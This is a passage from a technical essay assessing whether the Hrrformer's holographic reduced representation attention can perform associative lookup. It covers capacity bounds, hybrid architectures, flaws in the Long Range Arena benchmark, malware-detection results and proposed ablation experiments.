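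Earlier synthetic tests missed the difference between gated convolutions and attention because they required only one value at the end of each sequence. Arora and colleagues designed a test with many queries, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then return the right number for several of the letters. Their theory and experiments showed that gated convolutions need a larger width as the sequence gets longer, while attention can solve the task with a fixed width. The capacity law predicts a similar dependence on width for HRR, but they did not test an HRR model, and their theorem about gated convolutions doesn't cover one.

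The test would be straightforward to run on an HRR layer, but nobody appears to have published a result as of October 2026. The nearest evidence is the Associative LSTM's test with one to four assignments. MIMOFormer's recall score doesn't count, because that model binds whole inputs rather than key-value pairs. A useful test would compare an HRR layer with linear attention at the same total memory size as the number of stored random pairs increases. The HRR layer would also have to output the unbound vector or compare it with all candidates, and the published Hrrformer does neither.

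#### Lower bounds on computation

All fast models also face a limit that does not depend on their memory. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents, but that no algorithm can do so in truly subquadratic time, meaning time that grows no faster than T^(2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

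This result applies to the Hrrformer, provided its width grows much more slowly than T, because the proof covers every algorithm that runs fast enough. It would apply even if HRR retrieval were noiseless. But the result is about inputs that grow without limit, and doesn't show that a Hrrformer must fail at 16,384 positions or on a classification task.

#### Hybrids

Developers of fixed-size memories have responded to these limits by keeping some softmax attention. In *Zoology*, adding input-dependent sparse attention closed 97.4% of the gap to attention while keeping the running time subquadratic. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* describes two hybrids with delta-rule layers. One alternates these layers with sliding-window attention, and the other uses full attention in two layers. Both outperformed the transformer baselines.

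*Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses three layers of a refined delta rule for every layer of full attention. It reports better results than full attention and up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values. The full-attention layers still take quadratic time and their memory still grows with the sequence, so a hybrid reduces time and memory by a constant factor. These results suggest that most layers can use a compressed memory if a few have access to the original tokens. But the compressed memories here are matrices, so the results don't show whether an HRR vector would be large enough for the same role.

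### Learned vectors

The best objection to the noise calculation is that trained vectors need not behave like random ones. Plate's 1992 networks stored about ten times as many bits per number as random vectors do. Training could also teach a Hrrformer to ignore most of a file, or to give similar content similar keys.

Choosing better directions for the vectors helps very little when T is much larger than H'. The Welch bound, a standard result in coding theory, applies to any T vectors of length 1 in H' dimensions. The squared dot product between two different vectors must average at least

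(T − H') / (H'(T − 1))

The bound pairs kᵢ ⊛ vᵢ are unit vectors if the keys have unit Fourier magnitudes and the values have length 1. The crosstalk in one pair's score is the sum of its dot products with all the others. If the contents of different positions are independent and average to zero, these dot products cancel only by chance, so the variance of the crosstalk averages at least T/H' − 1. For Text, this bound is 61.5, compared with a variance of 62.5 for random vectors. Under these conditions, even ideal training would lower the standard deviation of the noise by less than 1%.

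Plate's result is consistent with this. His networks stored no more symbols than they had hidden units, and when T ≤ H' the bound is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out.

#### Storing less

Storing fewer pairs is more promising. Frady and colleagues find that when only a fraction p of the inputs contribute to the store, the sensitivity rises to √(N/(Mp)). A Hrrformer could approach this by learning keys or values close to zero for most tokens. But to read a byte with 99% accuracy from a head of width 64, it would have to suppress all but about two of the 4,000 positions. It would also have to choose which positions to keep before comparing them with any query, because every query in the head uses the same superposition.

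Repetition also reduces the noise. Suppose a file contains all 256 byte values equally often, and each value has the same key-value pair at every position. A head of width 32 then stores only 256 distinct pairs, and the noise falls from 22.6 to 2.8 times the signal. Averaging over eight heads would reduce it to 1.0. Such a store can give a rough idea of which bytes are common, but it contains no information about where they occur.

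Both routes reduce how much the store has to hold. They make it plausible that an HRR layer can learn a useful summary of a file, but they don't help it look up an arbitrary earlier item.

#### Making learned vectors obey the algebra

Several methods address a different problem, the distortion that some keys cause even when the store holds a single pair. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) divide each Fourier coefficient of a vector by its magnitude, which has the same effect as the projection in the hrr library. They reported that this improved retrieval more than 100-fold over numerically unstable HRRs.

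The projection removes the amplification that small coefficients cause, but not the crosstalk. The calculation at the start of this section already assumed unit magnitudes, and the noise on Text was still 7.9. Ganesan and colleagues used their vectors in a classifier that assigns several labels to each input. Abid and Furlong (2026) report in *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* that Ganesan and colleagues kept the random label vectors fixed during training, and that accuracy fell when the network learned them instead.

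In 2024, Alam, Oberle and colleagues replaced the Fourier transform with the Hadamard transform, which needs only additions and subtractions. In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, they simplify the resulting operation so that binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry and unbinding divides them. Binding therefore takes time proportional to H instead of H log H. Initializing the entries away from zero keeps the division stable. But they derive that the cosine similarity between a retrieved vector and the original is about 1/√T for T pairs, the same decline as in HRR. Multiplying the similarity by √T restores its average to 1 but enlarges the noise by the same factor.

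Abid and Furlong go further by learning vectors with unit-magnitude Fourier coefficients from data. Their Clifford-VAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short random code and learns to reconstruct the input from it. The encoder produces a distribution over angles, one angle for each free Fourier coefficient. The network samples only angles, so every coefficient has magnitude 1, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the coefficients into an ordinary HRR vector.

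They trained it on images of clothing and everyday objects, and ran three tests on vectors of width 128:

- When they added up vectors without binding, the learned vectors were as easy to recognise in the sum as random vectors with unit magnitudes.
- When they bound a vector repeatedly and then unbound it, the learned vectors again matched the random ones. Vectors from ordinary autoencoders lost the original after a few rounds.
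- When they stored several key-value pairs in one superposition, the learned vectors did better than random ones. This advantage disappeared at widths above 512, where all the methods converged.

The key-value result is the closest to what the Hrrformer does. It shows that learned vectors can have an advantage at small widths, but the cause of that advantage is unclear. Images resemble one another, so a retrieved vector may be similar to the right value partly because the stored values share features. High similarity would then overstate how well the store distinguishes one value from another. Abid and Furlong didn't use the vectors in an attention layer or store thousands of pairs.

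Their comparison of binding methods also shows that unit magnitudes improve retrieval. For a single stored pair, the similarity between the retrieved value and the original is 0.71 with ordinary random HRR vectors and 1.00 with vectors that have unit magnitudes. With 4,000 pairs, crosstalk would reduce even the second figure to about 0.016. The projection, the Hadamard binding and the Clifford-VAE can therefore bring learned vectors closer to the capacity limit, but they do not raise it.

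*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) builds the vectors from error-correcting codes instead of learning them, and binds them entry by entry. This design guarantees correct retrieval, rather than making it highly probable, as long as the superposition contains few enough items. With one choice of settings, vectors of width 256 can represent 4,096 objects, such as every combination of 64 keys and 64 values, and the paper's formula guarantees that dot products can identify the objects in a superposition of four. For random vectors of the same width, the capacity law predicts about six objects at an error rate of 1%.

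## Whether the benchmarks could detect missing retrieval

A layer that fails to look things up scores lower only on tests that require it to. None of the LRA or malware tasks requires a model to return the value paired earlier with a given key. Experiments published since the Hrrformer show that models with no query-key matching can score as well as transformers on LRA.

### What each LRA task demands

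Tay and colleagues built LRA to test long-range dependencies. They reported each task's required attention span as evidence that it does. For a trained transformer, this is the average distance between a position and the positions it attends to, weighted by the attention. The span was large on every task, so they concluded that a model has to do more than combine local information. But the span measures how far one trained model attends, which may be farther than the task requires. A head that spreads its weight evenly over T positions has a span of about T/3, or 341 pixels on Image, even if it has learned nothing about which positions matter. Tay and colleagues noted that a better model might attend over shorter ranges.

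A more direct test is to limit the distance over which a model can combine information. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks of four or six layers with kernels of different widths. A kernel of width 5 reaches two positions to either side in each layer. They compared the results with those of MEGA, a model that combines attention with a moving average along the sequence and had the best LRA scores they knew of.

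| Task | What the label depends on | Kernel of 5 | Kernel of 31 | Kernel of 61 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Evidence pooled from many words | 88.96 | 89.33 | 85.41 | 90.43 |
| Retrieval | Similarity of two document summaries | 90.32 | 89.46 | 89.04 | 91.25 |
| Image | Local patterns and their arrangement | 46.63 | 79.84 | 83.62 | 90.44 |
| ListOps | A nested calculation | 45.24 | 52.93 | 52.73 | 63.14 |
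| Pathfinder | Following a line across the picture | 51.80 | 51.20 | 72.28 | 96.01 |

On Text, with four layers and a kernel of 5, the output at each position depends on up to eight characters on either side. This is enough to recognise a word such as "dreadful", and pooling these outputs over the review gives a score within 1.5 points of MEGA's. The main difficulty seems to be learning words from letters. According to Tay and colleagues, models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the same reviews when the input is whole words, but only in the mid-60s when it is characters.

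Image also depends largely on local patterns, but wider context helps. ListOps uses nested expressions such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]], where the inner results are 2 and 5 and the answer is 5. An exact solution has to match brackets and pass inner results to the outer operators. No model here comes close to solving the task exactly, and a model can easily get some answers right by reading only the first operator and guessing 9 for a long MAX list and 0 for a long MIN list. Miralles-González and colleagues could not determine how much of MEGA's 63% accuracy comes from local patterns.

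Pathfinder is the least local of the five tasks. With a kernel of 31, six layers reach 90 pixels in either direction, just under three rows of the picture, and accuracy stays near chance. But the task requires following neighbouring dashes, which a model can do in many short steps without finding any item by its content.

The network with the kernel of 5 averages 64.6% over the five tasks, even though it scores at chance on Pathfinder. The deeper Hrrformer averages 60.83%. A model can therefore reach the Hrrformer's average without any long-range interaction before the final classification. The two models were trained differently, so these averages don't establish which design is better.

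#### The task named Retrieval

The Retrieval task measures how well a model can compress a document into a vector that is useful for comparison, although its name suggests a test of lookup. The model reads two scientific papers of 4,000 characters each and decides whether one cites the other. Tay and colleagues deliberately barred attention between the papers, so the model must encode each one separately. A linear classifier then receives the two encodings side by side.

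Associative recall requires a query, but in LRA's Retrieval task the model encodes the two papers separately, so it can't search one for the other's title or author. It can still record each paper's topic, which helps because papers on the same topic are more likely to cite each other. HGConv, which has no queries, scores 90.62% on this task with six layers and a kernel of 4 characters, so each position can draw on only itself and the 18 characters before it.

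### State-space models and pretrained transformers

The Hrrformer paper claims accuracy near the state of the art on LRA, but this holds only among attention models and close relatives such as F-Net. S4 averages 84.0% on the five tasks, 23 points more than the deeper Hrrformer, and scores 96.35% on Path-X, where the Hrrformer learned nothing. SGConv, a long convolution whose weights shrink with distance, does slightly better than S4. Alam and colleagues called state-space models "highly promising" but placed them outside the paper's scope because they wanted to study what recasting attention with HRR could achieve. That scope is fair for comparing attention methods, but it leaves open whether attention contributed to high scores.

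Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) found in *Never Train from Scratch* that the transformer's low LRA scores came mostly from how it was trained. They used self-pretraining, in which each model first learns to predict hidden or upcoming elements of the task's own training sequences, without labels, and then learns to classify. LRA's original rules put pretraining out of scope, but this method adds no outside data.

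| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | Chance |
| Similar size, self-pretrained | 59.75 | 89.27 | 88.64 | 74.22 | 88.45 | 87.73 |
| Larger transformer | 47.90 | 79.08 | 82.31 | 75.04 | 76.64 | 84.72 |
| Larger transformer, self-pretrained | 61.49 | 91.02 | 91.57 | 86.04 | 94.16 | 92.98 |
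| S4 | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 96.35 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 61.25 | 90.34 | 88.74 | 89.36 | 94.92 | 96.94 |

The second row uses Tay and colleagues' model configurations, with self-pretraining to predict masked elements. The larger transformer also uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between positions by rotating the queries and keys. On Path-X, each position could attend only to its own block of 4,096 pixels and the neighbouring blocks. Amos and colleagues also checked that self-pretraining still helped when models trained with and without it received the same total computation.

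Self-pretraining raised the original-size transformer's five-task average from 54.4% to 80.1% without changing its attention mechanism. The Hrrformer beat the original transformer by 6.4 points. Beating the transformer on LRA only shows that a model does what attention does if the transformer's score measures what attention can do. But the original score was more than 25 points below what the same design could reach, so a model can exceed it without having attention's abilities. Self-pretraining might also raise the Hrrformer's score, but nobody appears to have tried it.

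Miralles-González and colleagues reached a similar result without a separate pretraining stage. They altered the training pictures, shuffled the operands in ListOps, added easier Pathfinder examples, and had the text models fill in masked characters while learning to classify. Their transformer averaged 85.69% with these techniques and 64.98% without them. The larger transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 72.2%. Its design was much the same, but the gap between 64.98% and 72.2% is larger than the Hrrformer's original lead.

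gMLP has no queries or keys and mixes positions with learned weights that are the same for every input, yet it averaged 85.98% with the same techniques, level with the transformer. I think this is the clearest evidence that LRA can't detect missing query-key matching. It might still detect a model that can't move content between positions, because Pathfinder requires information to travel across the picture. The Hrrformer's 72.17% on Pathfinder could reflect that weakness, but the original transformer scored no better, so the comparison would need repeating with better training for both.

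Amos and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award for this work at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference. However, *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) still compares its model with the old 54.39% transformer result on LRA and claims "comprehensive advantages" on long sequences.

### Critiques and replacements

Some architectural work on LRA points to the same explanation as the small convolutions. *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) improved transformers on LRA by building a preference for smoothness and nearby positions into attention. Since a preference for nearby positions improves scores, LRA measures something besides the long-range dependencies it is meant to test.

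LRA also fails to predict how well a model handles language. Mamba, a state-space model whose memory depends on the input, does well at language modelling but poorly on LRA. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, attribute part of this to the way Mamba's inputs control what it forgets. Keeping some inputs and discarding others helps with language, where a few words carry most of a sentence's meaning, but there is little reason to favour pixels of one shade when an image is read pixel by pixel. They also found that Mamba's training on LRA was unstable, and that a single update sometimes reduced an accurate model to chance accuracy.

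A modified version of Mamba outperforms S4 on LRA and, in a preliminary test, matches the original Mamba on language. Its changes include a bias that doesn't depend on the input, which partly offsets Mamba's selectivity. So neither a high nor a low LRA score shows how well a layer selects by content.

Miralles-González and colleagues recommend replacing LRA with synthetic tasks in which the designer controls how far apart the relevant elements are. They also recommend standard training techniques, so that a test separates how much data a model needs from the distance over which it can use information. They left the design to future work. Machine learning on graphs has the same problem. *LRIM* (Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physics-based benchmark for graph models because existing benchmarks can't guarantee that their tasks depend on distant information. Associative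 recall already offers this guarantee for sequence models, because when the pairs are random, a model can do better than guessing only by using the right pair.

### LRA scores and malware accuracy

In the HGConv paper, Alam and colleagues argued that LRA is a poor guide to malware detection. They calculated how strongly models' scores on one task correlate with their scores on another. A coefficient of 1 means that the scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The coefficients range from 0.63 to 0.95 between pairs of LRA tasks and are lower between LRA and malware detection.

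| | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Drebin | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| EMBER | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The paper ranks nine models, but its correlation coefficients for LRA and EMBER can be reproduced from its tables only with eight models, leaving out F-Net, and with EMBER accuracy at 4,096 bytes. With so few models, a coefficient of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. Alam and colleagues write that average LRA performance is uncorrelated with every malware task, which is too strong for Kaggle and Drebin but reasonable for EMBER. Even without Luna-256, which has by far the lowest EMBER accuracy of the eight, all five EMBER coefficients are between −0.14 and 0.10.

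The high correlations between LRA tasks are also less informative than they look. S4, SGConv and HGConv score far above the five attention models on most tasks, and two separated groups produce a high correlation even if the order within each group is random. The correlation between Image and Pathfinder falls from 0.95 to about −0.1 when only the attention models, including the Hrrformer, are compared. The Hrrformer's claim rests on comparisons within that group, where model rankings don't reliably agree even between LRA tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the top three of eleven models on LRA changed with the choice of tasks. For example, leaving out ListOps removes the standard transformer from the top three.

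The low correlation with EMBER isn't evidence that EMBER tests retrieval. HGConv reaches 91.19% from the first 1,024 bytes of a file, slightly more than the Hrrformer's best result at any length, and gains only 2.4 points with 16 times as many bytes. Alam and colleagues explain that most of the important features are near the beginning of the file. Since HGConv gets these results from windows of 32 bytes, EMBER can't show whether a model can retrieve a particular item from elsewhere in the file.

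### Does classification need exact lookup?

The best defence of the Hrrformer is that it was built to classify very long sequences, so a test of lookup may measure something its users don't need. Some programs are long enough to require such a classifier. An antivirus system that reads raw bytes only has to output whether the file is malicious. If a few fragments are enough to determine that, it can pool them without knowing which fragments belong together.

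Successful malware models support this defence. MalConv, an earlier convolutional network, could handle sequences of two million steps. It uses max pooling, which keeps only each learned filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* made MalConv's memory use independent of file length, so memory no longer limited the length of the input. The new version also has a gating mechanism that lets features from distant parts of a file interact, which suggests that its designers expected simple pooling to miss something.

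Exact lookup could help in some cases. A Windows program often calls a system function through an address listed in a table elsewhere in the file. An analyst has to match the address with its entry in the table to find out which function an instruction calls. A model that could do this might recognise malicious behaviour that no short fragment reveals. The malware results don't rule this out, because the benchmarks report overall accuracy, and such cases may be rare or have easier clues.

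On balance, the defence that lookup doesn't matter for these tasks supports the Hrrformer as a classifier, but not the claim that it does what attention does, because good accuracy on such tasks can't be evidence of lookup. The defence would also give someone who only needs a label for a long file more reason to choose HGConv, a faster and more accurate competitor.

### Experiments that would separate the views

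As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published any of the following tests on the Hrrformer. They don't require large models.

#### Associative recall with different lengths and widths

The recall test proposed earlier should vary the number of random pairs T and the head width H' independently. An HRR layer would need a learned classifier to map its unbound vector to one of the possible values. For random vectors, the earlier estimate of 31 stored numbers per pair gives the following limits for choosing among 256 values with 99% accuracy.

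| Width of one head | Pairs in an HRR superposition | Pairs in linear attention's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 132 |
| 256 | 8 | 2,114 |
| 1,024 | 33 | 33,825 |

The case for HRR attention would be much stronger if a trained HRR layer stored far more pairs than the table allows, because the random-vector estimate would then not apply to trained vectors. If the number of pairs it could store grew only in proportion to H', the capacity objection would be right. GHRR with the same total number of entries should do about as well as HRR, and GHRR with one row per token should behave like softmax attention.

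The test should also be run on the published Hrrformer, without modifying the model. Its answers can depend only on the few scores that reach each position, so I expect it to do badly on long lists even at large widths. A good result would show that it had learned to encode values in those scores.

#### Predicting tokens

Researchers could train the causal version of the layer described earlier on ordinary text, alongside a softmax transformer of the same size. The loss should be measured separately for tokens that complete a phrase from earlier in the text, as Arora and colleagues did for gated convolutions. Missing retrieval is the likely cause if the Hrrformer has a higher loss than the transformer mainly on those tokens, whereas an equal gap on all tokens means it has a more general problem.

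Self-pretraining is a version of this test that takes less compute and needs no causal mask. To fill in the missing letter in "dre_dful", a model has to bring information from the neighbouring letters to the gap. The six-layer Hrrformer could bring only the 48 numbers described earlier. Self-pretraining raised a transformer's score on Text by 25 points, so it would be informative to see whether the Hrrformer gains a similar amount.

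#### Replacing parts of the layer

Recall and language tests show what the layer is capable of, but not whether it uses those capabilities on malware or LRA. The equal-weights ablation suggested earlier, along with two others, could help test that.

| Change | What remains | Meaning if accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Give every position the weight 1/T | Separate processing of each position, then pooling | The task doesn't need the layer's weights |
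| Replace β with one learned vector for all inputs | Scores based on each position's own content | The scores don't need information from the rest of the input |
| Bind each key to the value from a random other position | The same keys and values, without their original pairing | The task doesn't need key-value associations |

The second change still leaves positions slightly connected, because the softmax divides every weight by a shared total. The third change tests binding most directly, because it removes only the information about which value belongs to which key and keeps the store's size and nearly all of its statistics. If accuracy fell by several points over repeated runs, that would be the first direct evidence that Alam and colleagues' model uses retrieval on these tasks.

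Each model should train from scratch with the change in place, since a model trained with the ordinary layer might fail only because the altered scores are unfamiliar. At 4,096 bytes, the Hrrformer took about seven minutes per epoch on EMBER and trained for ten epochs, so all three runs would take less than four hours on the same hardware.
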